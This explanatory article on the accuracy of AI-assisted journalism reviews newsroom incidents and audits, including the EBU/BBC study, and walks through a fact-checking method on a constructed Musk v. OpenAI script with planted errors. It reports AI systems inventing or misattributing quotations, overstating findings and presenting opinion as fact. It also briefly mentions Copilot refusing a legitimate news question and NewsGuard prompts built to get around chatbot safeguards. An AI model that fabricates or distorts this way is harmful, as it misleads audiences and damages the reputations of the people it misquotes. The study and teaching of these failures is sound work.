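The press team of the journal *Science* tested ChatGPT Plus for a year, mostly in 2024. Each week the writers picked two papers they had already summarised for reporters, about 64 in all, and had ChatGPT summarise them with three prompts. One prompt asked for a general summary, one asked for a summary that a high-school reader could follow, and one set out the team's own template. The writers then scored the summaries.

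Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the study, recalled in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that ChatGPT's average scores were between two and three out of five. ChatGPT could restate a paper in plain language but seldom explained how it fitted into earlier research. It called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team told it to stop using the word. It did better on review articles, probably because a person had already explained the research in them.

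The most serious error was a headline that presented a correlation as a cause. A study had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia risk, but ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds," according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025). Eisenstadt said an editor would have had to read the whole paper, including the methods, to catch the error.

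The writers knew which summaries were ChatGPT's and were comparing them with their own, so they had a reason to be harsh. Eisenstadt defends using them as judges because only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. The team used GPT-4-era models without the step-by-step reasoning of later ones, so its scores are weak evidence about current tools.

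### Whether newer models are more careful

Nobody appears to have repeated either test on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measures certainty instead of scope. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for The New York Times. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original.

Five mostly small models changed the certainty in 44 to 75 per cent of cases. Larger models did not solve the problem:

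| Model | Certainty changed | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so it is more likely to make a settled result sound doubtful than the reverse. Journalists covering the same findings changed the certainty in 23.9 per cent of cases, but they were writing real stories, not following the instruction given to the model. The percentages also depend on subjective judgements of certainty. The 129 people who compared pairs of sentences often disagreed, although the AI judge matched their average view better than a typical person did.

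The share of changed news rewrites fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent when the models were told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. The advice on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, is contradictory. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalisations at a temperature of zero, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at that setting. A newsroom can't rely on either zero or a higher temperature to prevent both errors.

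Part of the reason AI-assisted coverage overstates findings may be that models favor sweeping statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how models, laypeople and scientists rated unqualified claims about whole groups. Models rated them highest, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for science reporting.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more favourable results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without any hallucinations or distortions. But the larger models left out more of what the experts had included than the smaller ones did, and leaving out a limitation can overstate a result. Answering set questions about a paper is also easier than deciding what belongs in a summary.

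*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports human checks of research papers written by AI systems. In the four papers with a full breakdown, the checkers found one error among 559 numbers and five among 150 claims. The recurring error was a claim that extended to methods or settings the study had not covered. Four papers are too few to give a reliable rate, but Singha Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of AI research reports, where even very recent systems drew conclusions stronger than their sources.

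### Keeping the scope in a draft

The list of claims that a reporter prepares before drafting should therefore have a line for scope. For the lattice result, it might read "certain structured lattices; needs a large quantum computer; far too slow to break ML-KEM or ML-DSA in its present form". To fill it in, the reporter can ask the model, for example, which version of the system the researchers attacked, what they compared their method with and what they assumed, and then confirm the answers in the paper.

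A presenter could then say: "Anthropic has found a quantum method that solves some very large lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. Cryptographers who reviewed it say it falls far short of breaking today's standards, though they expect improvements." This takes longer to read aloud than "AI cracks encryption", but still less than 15 seconds.

Reporters should give an AI tool the whole paper, because abstracts can overstate findings too. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one model judged how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, mostly outside the social sciences and humanities, it rated the result as more strongly stated in the abstract than in the discussion section. If the discussion is behind a paywall, an AI tool may have read only the abstract, so a reporter should get the full text or ask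 the researchers about the finding's limits before using the tool's summary.

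## Checking an AI-assisted script before publication

Careful drafting still leaves errors in a script, so someone has to find them before publication. Several large newsrooms have relied on people to do this, with poor results.

### How human review has worked in newsrooms

In December 2025, the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which makes an AI audio briefing for each user of its app. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) describes an internal review before the launch, in which testers failed between 68 and 84 per cent of scripts over three rounds. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes", but the product team still recommended a release, with a label warning of errors. After the launch, staff reported misattributed and invented quotations, and said the tool sometimes presented a source's opinion as the Post's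 own position.

Those failure rates probably overstate the share of scripts with a serious error, because the Post had told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. A Post spokesperson said that the product was clearly marked as a beta version and that companies normally develop digital products this way. That is a fair defence of a flaw like a clumsy menu, but a weak defence of an invented quotation, which harms the person misquoted even if the product is labelled a beta.

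Two of Politico's AI tools published without review, the last level of delegation. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers that cited the work of Politico's journalists. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with the journalists' union, which required human oversight and notice of new AI tools. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports.

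NewsGuild is the parent union, so this is the winning side's account. The ruling concerned a contract and did not measure how often the tools were wrong. Politico argued that the live summaries were not "newsgathering", the activity the contract's standards covered, according to an article from a press-release feed on the Mammoth Times (2025) site. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that the company later agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries.

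Bloomberg put AI-written bullet-point summaries at the top of its reporters' stories. By the end of March 2025, it had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Price (2025) in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bloomberg took down one summary because it gave no source for when tariffs would start, and another because it wrongly said that the United Steelworkers opposed a mill owner's plans.

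Bloomberg replied that 99 per cent of its summaries met its editorial standards. The 36 corrections would fit that figure if Bloomberg had published about 3,600 summaries. At that rate, someone who read ten summaries a day would see a substandard one about every ten days. Bloomberg also said its journalists had "full control" over the summaries, but *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they could not stop the tool from publishing errors.

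The most discouraging case for anyone who relies on editing is CNET, which in 2023 corrected 41 of 77 AI-drafted stories that editors had already worked on. CNET audited the stories after outsiders found errors in one. Connie Guglielmo, then editor-in-chief, said in CNET's defence that only a small number needed substantial correction and that people make mistakes too.

### A script with four planted errors

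A claim sheet gives an editor a specific task, unlike an instruction to "review" the script. It is a table that lists each checkable claim in the script with its source passage, speaker and claim status. A reporter's list of claims from before drafting is a useful start, but the checker should build the sheet from the finished script, because the model may have added claims that aren't on the list.

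Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a good practice case. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later sued the company, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The two sentences below are an invented example of what a podcast might have said on the evening of Monday, 18 May 2026, when the trial ended, and they contain four deliberate errors.

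> Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned OpenAI into a business behind the back of Elon Musk, who had donated $134 billion to it as a charity. On Monday a jury in Oakland dismissed Musk's claims, deciding that the two men had done nothing unlawful.

The names, the place and the day are right, and the sentences fit together. A listener who had not followed the trial would have no reason to doubt them.

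The first job is to split the script into claims, making a cut wherever one part could be true and the next part false. These two sentences contain seven:

1. Altman and Brockman turned OpenAI into a business.
2. They did it behind Musk's back.
3. Musk donated money to OpenAI.
4. The amount was $134 billion.
5. A jury in Oakland reached a decision on Monday.
6. The jury dismissed Musk's claims.
7. The jury decided that Altman and Brockman had done nothing unlawful.

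A checker who works sentence by sentence would find both sentences partly right and might let them through. Separating claims 1 and 2 matters most here, because nobody disputes that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, but the two sides disagree about whether Musk knew and approved.

### Filling in the claim sheet

For each claim, the checker looks for a passage in the best available source. For a verdict, that is the form the jurors filled in. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jurors needed to answer only two of the form's eight questions. In *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the lawyer Chakraborty explains that they answered yes to both, which asked whether Musk had waited too long to bring his claims of breach of charitable trust (Question 1) and unjust enrichment (Question 3). The form's instructions were then to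 skip the rest.

News reports of the same verdict disagree on such details. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), otherwise the most useful account, reports that the jurors stopped at the first question and that they found for Microsoft, which Musk had accused of aiding the breach. According to Chakraborty and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the jury never reached the question about Microsoft, and the judge dismissed that claim. A checker who had only one of these reports would not know that they disagree.

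The completed sheet might look like this. Its entries on money and the arguments at trial also draw on AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which carries a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

| Claim | What the source supports | Speaker | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
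| 1. Turned OpenAI into a business | OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and the nonprofit owns about a quarter of it (Daily Journal) | Both sides | Undisputed in this narrower form | Report as part of Musk's accusation |
| 2. Behind Musk's back | Musk accused them of this (AP); OpenAI's lawyers said he had supported a for-profit arm (Michigan Public) | Musk | Allegation, denied | Attribute it and add the denial |
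| 3. Musk donated money | He "donated" it (Law360) | Both sides | Undisputed; its conditions are in dispute | Keep |
| 4. $134 billion | He gave $38 million; his expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the gifts (Daily Journal) | Musk's damages expert | Testimony, with no ruling on it | Change to $38 million |
| 5. A jury decided on Monday | The presiding juror dated the form 18 May 2026 (Chakraborty) | Jury | On record | Keep |
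| 6. The jury dismissed the claims | The jury advised; the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (AP) | Judge | Ruling | Name the judge's part |
| 7. Nothing unlawful | The jury answered only questions about timing (Chakraborty) | Jury | No finding | Replace with what the jury found |

### Names, figures and quotations

Exact matching comes next because a program can do most of it. The program would find all three names in the sources. It should check them against a court document, not just a news report, since MLex's notice about the verdict form misspells the chief executive's name as "San Altman".

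The program would also find "$134 billion", so it would not flag the second planted error. A person has to read the words around the number to catch it. Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for an hour about what OpenAI might have to pay when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. The figure, about 3,500 times what Musk gave OpenAI, is therefore an estimate from one side's witness on a question the court no longer needed to answer.

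The larger figure can mislead even in a correct sentence. Michigan Public reports that up to $150 billion was at stake. "Musk sued for $134 billion" would lead many listeners to think he wanted the money for himself, when he wanted it to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) could even suggest that he had lost that sum. It also presents the appeal as under way, while the article reports only that he said he would appeal. A short script can omit the number, and a longer one could explain that an expert hired by Musk traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

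Even the verb used for Musk's $38 million needs checking. AP describes him as "investing" it, which suggests a stake in the company, while Law360 and Daily Journal write that he donated it, which fits a gift to a nonprofit.

The constructed script contains no quotations, but a producer would probably want one. The obvious choice is "You can't steal a charity", the refrain of Musk's lawyer Steven Molo. AP reports that Musk himself said "it's not OK to steal a charity" on the witness stand. If the script credited Molo's line to Musk, a text search would find the line in Daily Journal's story but miss the wrong attribution.

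Reporters differ slightly on what Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said after the verdict. Law360 has her saying that the evidence for the jury's finding "is" substantial, while The American Bazaar has "was". The difference is harmless, but it shows that the quotes come from reporters' notes and not a transcript. Until a transcript is available, the script should quote only the words on which the reports agree, such as "a substantial amount of evidence".

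### Speaker, status and the missing side

Of the other three planted errors, the allegation in claim 2 is the easiest to fix. The script needs to say "Musk accused" and include the reply. Missing responses are worth a separate pass through the script, because a missing denial has no row on the sheet until someone adds it. The first sentence lacks OpenAI's answer, and the second doesn't mention that Musk said he would appeal after losing.

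The error about the jury's role is harder to notice, because juries normally decide cases. This jury was advisory, so it recommended a verdict that the judge could reject. A checker could have learned this before the trial from Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once, dismissed the claims orally and promised a short written ruling. Michigan Public still reported in its headline that the jury dismissed them, although its article explains that the jury was advisory.

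The last error is the most serious. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, but the script presents the verdict as a finding that they were innocent.

Specialist legal outlets made much the same mistake that day. Law360's opening sentence said the jury had cleared OpenAI of the allegations, though its second paragraph gave the real ground. MLex reported a verdict that the defendants "did not breach" the trust. Daily Journal's *Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders* (2026) said the jury found OpenAI "not liable for breach", which is legally defensible but sounds like a verdict on its conduct. The verdict form settles claim 7, but a checker who searched the news instead would have found confirmation of the claim in good publications.

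Statements by the lawyers and parties outside court can't replace the verdict form either. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", but that question wasn't on the form. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but nobody had found that they did. Molo accurately said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", but called the evidence strong in the same sentence.

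A corrected script could read:

> Elon Musk accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning OpenAI, a nonprofit to which he had donated $38 million, into a business without his knowledge. They disputed this, and OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm. On Monday a jury advising the judge in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed those claims, so the court did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had done anything unlawful. Musk plans to appeal.

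This takes about 15 seconds longer to read aloud. It avoids the term "advisory jury", which most listeners won't know, and it says "too late" without giving the deadline because the limit differed between the two claims. Fortune (2026) refers to a three-year limit, but The American Bazaar lists separate cut-off dates: 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment.

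The wording is limited to "those claims" because Musk also had antitrust claims that this trial did not cover. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported a week later that Musk's lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on them. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that by 10 July Musk had won an order that could lead to the court considering them. Anyone reusing the May script later in the year would have to recheck the docket first.

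### A second reader, and a new check after every edit

The person who fills in the sheet gets used to the script, so somebody else should read it before publication. The second reader should mark the claims independently, working from the script and the original documents, and then compare the marks with the sheet. This can reveal claims missing from the sheet. If the second reader starts from the finished sheet, its neat table will make the script look well supported before they have checked any sources.

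The second reader also needs the power to stop publication, which the Post's testers did not have and Bloomberg's staff said they lacked. The Post's rule that testers fail anything doubtful suits a script about an accused person. For a podcast, the second reader should also listen to the finished audio, because Post staff reported mispronunciations, among other faults, and a synthetic voice can stress the wrong word.

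The script needs checking again after any further AI edit. If a producer asks a model to cut the corrected script by a third, "found that Musk had sued too late" could become "found against Musk", which again leaves unclear whether the finding was about timing or conduct. The model could also drop "The judge accepted the finding and dismissed those claims". Ordinary text-comparison software will show every change in seconds, and the checker can then go back to the rows for those sentences.

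The checker should also read the sentences around each change, even if the software marks no change in them. If the model deletes OpenAI's reply, the accusation beside it keeps the same wording but is left unanswered. The title, episode description, captions and thumbnail need checking too, because a model often writes them after the script has passed review.

### How many errors get through

Even a low error rate per claim can produce many faulty scripts. Suppose a script makes 40 claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent, which leaves about a 33 per cent chance of at least one error.

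Even a short script can contain 40 claims. The constructed Musk script has seven claims in 44 words, and at that density 40 claims would take less than two minutes to read aloud.

If a review catches 80 per cent of the errors, the chance that a given claim is still wrong falls to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of at least one error in the script falls from 33 per cent to about 8 per cent. But a podcast that publishes five reviewed scripts a week has the same 33 per cent chance of at least one error each week as a single unreviewed script.

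The figures of 1 and 80 per cent are illustrative, but CNET's record suggests they are not absurd. If each of its 77 stories had made 40 claims, an error rate of just under 2 per cent after editing would have been enough to put errors in 41 of the stories.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a transcript swaps two speakers' names, every claim taken from their exchange may be wrong. Suppose the 40 claims come from ten passages, four from each, and each passage has a 1 per cent chance of an error that makes all four of its claims wrong. The average number of wrong claims per script is the same as before, but fewer scripts contain any.

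| Review | Chance of at least one error if errors are independent | Chance if they come four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors, one by one | 8% | 6% |
| Catches 80%, and rechecks the whole passage after finding one | 8% | Less than 0.1% |

When errors cluster, fewer scripts are faulty, but each faulty script contains more errors, about four. Ordinary review also becomes less effective. A reviewer who has an 80 per cent chance of catching each error will catch all four only 41 per cent of the time, and will often correct three and publish the fourth.

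The remedy is in the last row. When a checker finds one error, every other claim from the same passage should go back to "unchecked". The chance of missing all four errors is tiny, so the checker will find at least one in almost any cluster. This works only if the checker uses a better source than the one that caused the errors. If the checker compares the script with the same bad transcript, all four claims will match and the 10 per cent figure will not change.

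### AI tools as checkers

A second model is tempting as a reviewer because it costs little and can recheck the whole sheet after each edit. If it caught half of the errors that the human reviewer misses, the chance of a faulty script would fall from 8 to about 4 per cent.

It might not catch half. Models can miss the same things that other models and people miss. Both models that Kwon tested missed at least half of the misleading notes because they did not check whether the notes had kept the source of a claim. The AI judges in Park and colleagues' study differed widely in how often they reported lost attribution. Web search adds a further problem in a case like Musk's, because a checker could easily confirm that the jury "cleared" OpenAI by finding legal press reports that use such wording.

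The human reviewer may also become less careful, because people tend to check less when a machine has already approved something. Psychologists call this automation bias. Fluent writing, like the false quotations that got past Rosenbaum's editors, encourages it. If a reviewer who used to catch 80 per cent of errors catches only 60 per cent because a model is checking too, and the model catches half of the rest, the chance of a faulty script is back at 8 per cent, the same as without the model.

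For this reason the person should finish checking before seeing the model's results. It is better to give the model one claim and the court document than to ask "Is this script accurate?", which can easily produce a fluent yes. The model should be asked to copy the passage that supports the claim, name the speaker and state whether the passage is an allegation, testimony, a ruling or a finding. An ordinary program can then confirm that the passage exists, as in Guan's system, and a person can compare the speaker and status with the sheet. Any disagreement is a reason to reopen the document. The person should rely less on agreement, especially if the same model drafted the script.

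Some AI checkers look for bias rather than accuracy. Nieman Lab reported in July 2025 that Law360 had begun requiring its journalists in May to run every story through an AI bias detector, and that their union had asked for its use to be voluntary. In a story about President Trump's deployment of the National Guard in Los Angeles, the tool flagged the framing of a sentence as possibly critical of the administration. The sentence noted that no president had deployed the Guard without a governor's request in 60 years. The tool also suggested replacing "pushed back", used to describe a judge who had ruled against the government, with a milder word such as "disagreed".

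A tool like this can prompt a useful second look at a loaded verb. Making it compulsory in court reporting is risky because a judge's ruling may be one-sided, and an accurate report of it will then sound one-sided too. Changing "pushed back" to "disagreed" would lose more in accuracy than it gained in neutrality, since a judge who rules against the government has done more than disagree. A check for slanted language may also miss "cleared", which sounds neutral but describes something the Musk jury did not do.

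A newsroom can measure how good its checkers are by planting errors in old scripts, as in the Musk example, mixing these with sound scripts and counting how many errors each person or model finds. The test needs a fair number of errors, because a reviewer who finds 8 out of 10 might have a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, while finding 40 out of 50 narrows the range to between 66 and 90. The newsroom should also count false alarms and keep separate scores for wrong figures, lost attributions and misreported rulings, because a checker who finds nearly every wrong number may still miss a phrase like "the jury cleared".

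## Measuring how often AI-assisted news is wrong

Planting errors in old scripts shows how well a newsroom's checkers work, but not how often the news that reaches an audience is wrong. To estimate that, researchers run audits, which check a defined sample of published or generated news against stated criteria. Recent audits have produced headline figures of 45, 41, 35 and 28 per cent, but none of these measures the rate at which AI gets the news wrong.

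### How to read an audit

An audit's percentage depends on what the researchers counted. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results. About 1 in 9 factual claims in the summaries had no support in the pages cited. That figure is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent, because it is a share of claims rather than of whole answers. If every answer made ten claims, each with an independent 1 in 9 chance of lacking support, about 69 per cent of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

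The measured error rate depends just as much on what counts as an error. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims in the Overviews were fabrications, and the rest lacked a citation. A total combines missing links with wrongly named defendants, so anyone worried about false accusations needs the figures for each category.

A test's result applies to the kind of questions it sampled. Questions that people commonly type into a chatbot show how it performs in ordinary use. Questions built around a known falsehood test whether it can resist being misled, which is harder. Little can be inferred from either kind about how accurately a chatbot would describe a trial that only one local paper covered.

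Who judged the texts also matters. Judges may have an interest in the result or know which texts an AI wrote. They may disagree with each other, as the researchers in Park and colleagues' study often did.

Without a human baseline, an error rate can't show whether AI has made the news less accurate, because reporters make mistakes too. Results also apply mainly to the model versions the researchers tested, so a study of a free chatbot from spring 2025 is weak evidence about a paid one in late 2026.

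### The EBU and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of AI assistants. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, after lifting any technical blocks on AI tools, so the assistants had better access to their sites than usual.

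The 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to core questions and 353 to local ones without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue is a mistake that could materially mislead a reader.

Forty-five per cent of the core answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 per cent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. The accuracy figure combines factual mistakes and inaccurate quotations, which the table separates using the counts in the report's appendix.

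| Share of answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations (only answers that contain them) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

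Gemini has by far the highest overall rate of significant issues but the lowest rate of significant factual mistakes. Its overall rate is high because 42 per cent of its answers gave no direct link to a source, and 54 per cent made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to RTVE and other sources". The EBU suspects that the request to use a broadcaster's sources prompted this wording. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing issues falls from 31 to 18 per cent. A headline saying that Gemini gets the news wrong three-quarters of the time would therefore misreport the study.

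The quotation figure covers 1,053 answers to core questions. Answers to the broadcasters' local questions also contained faulty quotations. In one answer, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and apparently made up two other quotations, including one from the city council.

The 6 per cent figure for opinion presented as fact is the closest measure of attribution loss. For example, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it. But 6 per cent is probably too low for trials. The core questions included how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, which involves hardly any opinion. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers to that question had a significant issue, compared with 40 per cent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The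 assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines involving several parties, and topics where they had to attribute claims properly, all of which are usually present in a long trial.

### Answers about courts and the law

None of the 30 core questions followed a trial from day to day, but the wider set of answers includes several legal errors. The BBC asked about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court had quashed after he spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened their investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, they began the new investigation while the appeal was under way. The journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair" to the police, because it implied that they waited for the court before looking for the real killer.

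Two other answers misstated the law. Gemini told the BBC that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy is illegal in Czechia, but Czech law neither prohibits nor permits it.

In early June 2025, Copilot refused to answer a question from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was then facing accusations of abusing patients. A refusal can't defame anyone, but it keeps the public from learning about a major case. The EBU left refusals out of its ratings, so an assistant could improve its score by declining hard questions. This had little effect on the results because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

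In the BBC's first round, which used answers from December 2024, a Gemini answer left it "up to each individual to decide" whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent or guilty, although a court had convicted her, Press Gazette reported. Presenting a verdict as a matter of opinion misstates a claim's status just as presenting a charge as a verdict does. A Copilot answer in the same round wrongly stated that Gisèle Pelicot had uncovered the crimes against her when she began having blackouts, according to Nieman Lab. She learned of them when French police showed her videos from her husband's devices.

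### How far to trust the EBU's figures

Professional journalists checked the answers against named sources, and each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported. This review could remove false alarms but was less likely to find errors the first journalist had missed.

Broadcasters probably judged answers by different standards. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across the 23 sets of evaluations. Each set contained about 120 core answers, so chance alone would usually move a result by no more than about nine percentage points from the average. The EBU suggests that language, the availability of sources and differences in how journalists applied the ratings could explain some of the remaining variation.

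The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome. They were judging how AI companies treat broadcasters' work, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. This interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and the report shows many of the faulty answers beside the sources that contradict them. But it is a reason to give more weight to errors that anyone can verify, such as an invented quotation, than to judgements that an answer lacked context.

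The study has no human baseline, because the same journalists did not also rate a set of broadcasters' own stories. The report acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make errors of these types.

### Change since the BBC's first round

To see whether the assistants had improved, the BBC compared only its own evaluations, which covered 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but with samples of this size, that difference could be due to chance.

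Two changes in method, with opposite expected effects, complicate the comparison. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which should have made improvement harder. But the international project had to set its questions further in advance, so the second round probably contained fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants.

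The error rate for quotations seems to have stayed about the same between the two rounds, but the published figures are not comparable enough to confirm it. In the first round, 13 per cent of the quotations credited to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). The second round's figure of 12 per cent is a share of the answers that contain quotations, and one answer can contain several.

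### American newspapers

The EBU's study covers what assistants tell people directly. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) studied published articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text.

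Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human. The flagged share was 1.7 per cent at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. It varied by subject, from 27.7 per cent for weather to 5.2 per cent for crime, law and justice.

The crime figure is the share of articles that Pangram flagged, not the share that contained errors, and it matches the overall share of AI-generated articles only by coincidence. About 11 per cent of the sample concerned crime and the law, so the figure represents roughly 1,000 articles in three months. Pangram also can't detect whether a reporter used AI to transcribe a hearing or search a court file before writing the story unaided, so the share of crime stories that involved AI in some way could be much higher.

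Among articles that closely resembled others in the sample, Pangram labelled 3.1 per cent of exact copies as AI-generated, compared with 14.3 per cent of versions with similar content but different wording. This suggests that some newspapers use AI to rewrite stories already published elsewhere.

Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed AI use. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 had one that allowed AI, and 2 had one that prohibited it.

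The researchers manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. In one local paper's report of a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not appear in the transcript, although many resembled what people had said. Another newspaper misstated its own print schedule as five days a week instead of two.

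With 100 articles in each group, the true error rates could plausibly be from 32 to 51 per cent for AI-labelled articles and from 2 to 11 per cent for the others. The gap is far too wide to be chance, but AI may not explain all of it. The researchers did not match the two groups by subject or newspaper. AI-labelled articles came disproportionately from small newspapers, which may have fewer editors and make more mistakes whether or not they use AI. The researchers also don't report hiding the labels from the reviewers, and reviewers who expect hallucinations may look harder for them.

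The detector, Pangram, appears to raise few false alarms, although the paper's authors have an interest in showing that it works. Two of them, Emi and Spero, wrote the technical report on Pangram, and the company is among the authors' affiliations. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT was released, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, false alarms would make up about 1 per cent of the flagged news articles. It is harder to know how many AI-written articles Pangram missed. A rival detector, GPTZero, classified 108 of 500 articles differently after Pangram had labelled them AI-generated, so the choice of detector could change which articles are in the sample.

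If the sample rates held for the whole collection, AI-generated articles with a hallucination would make up about 2 per cent of all articles, and human-written articles with one about 4.5 per cent. Human-written articles were less likely to contain one, but there were 17 times as many of them. The 41 per cent figure therefore does not mean that AI caused most of the errors in these newspapers.

### NewsGuard's tests with false claims

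NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly runs adversarial tests, in which testers try to make chatbots repeat falsehoods. For the August 2025 audit, they used three prompts for each of ten false claims then circulating, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). The neutral prompt was a question about the claim, the leading prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the malicious prompt was designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

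NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, their non-response rate fell from 31 per cent to zero, according to NewsGuard figures quoted in the EBU report. The chatbots repeated more false claims but also corrected more of them. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate improved from 49 to 35 per cent.

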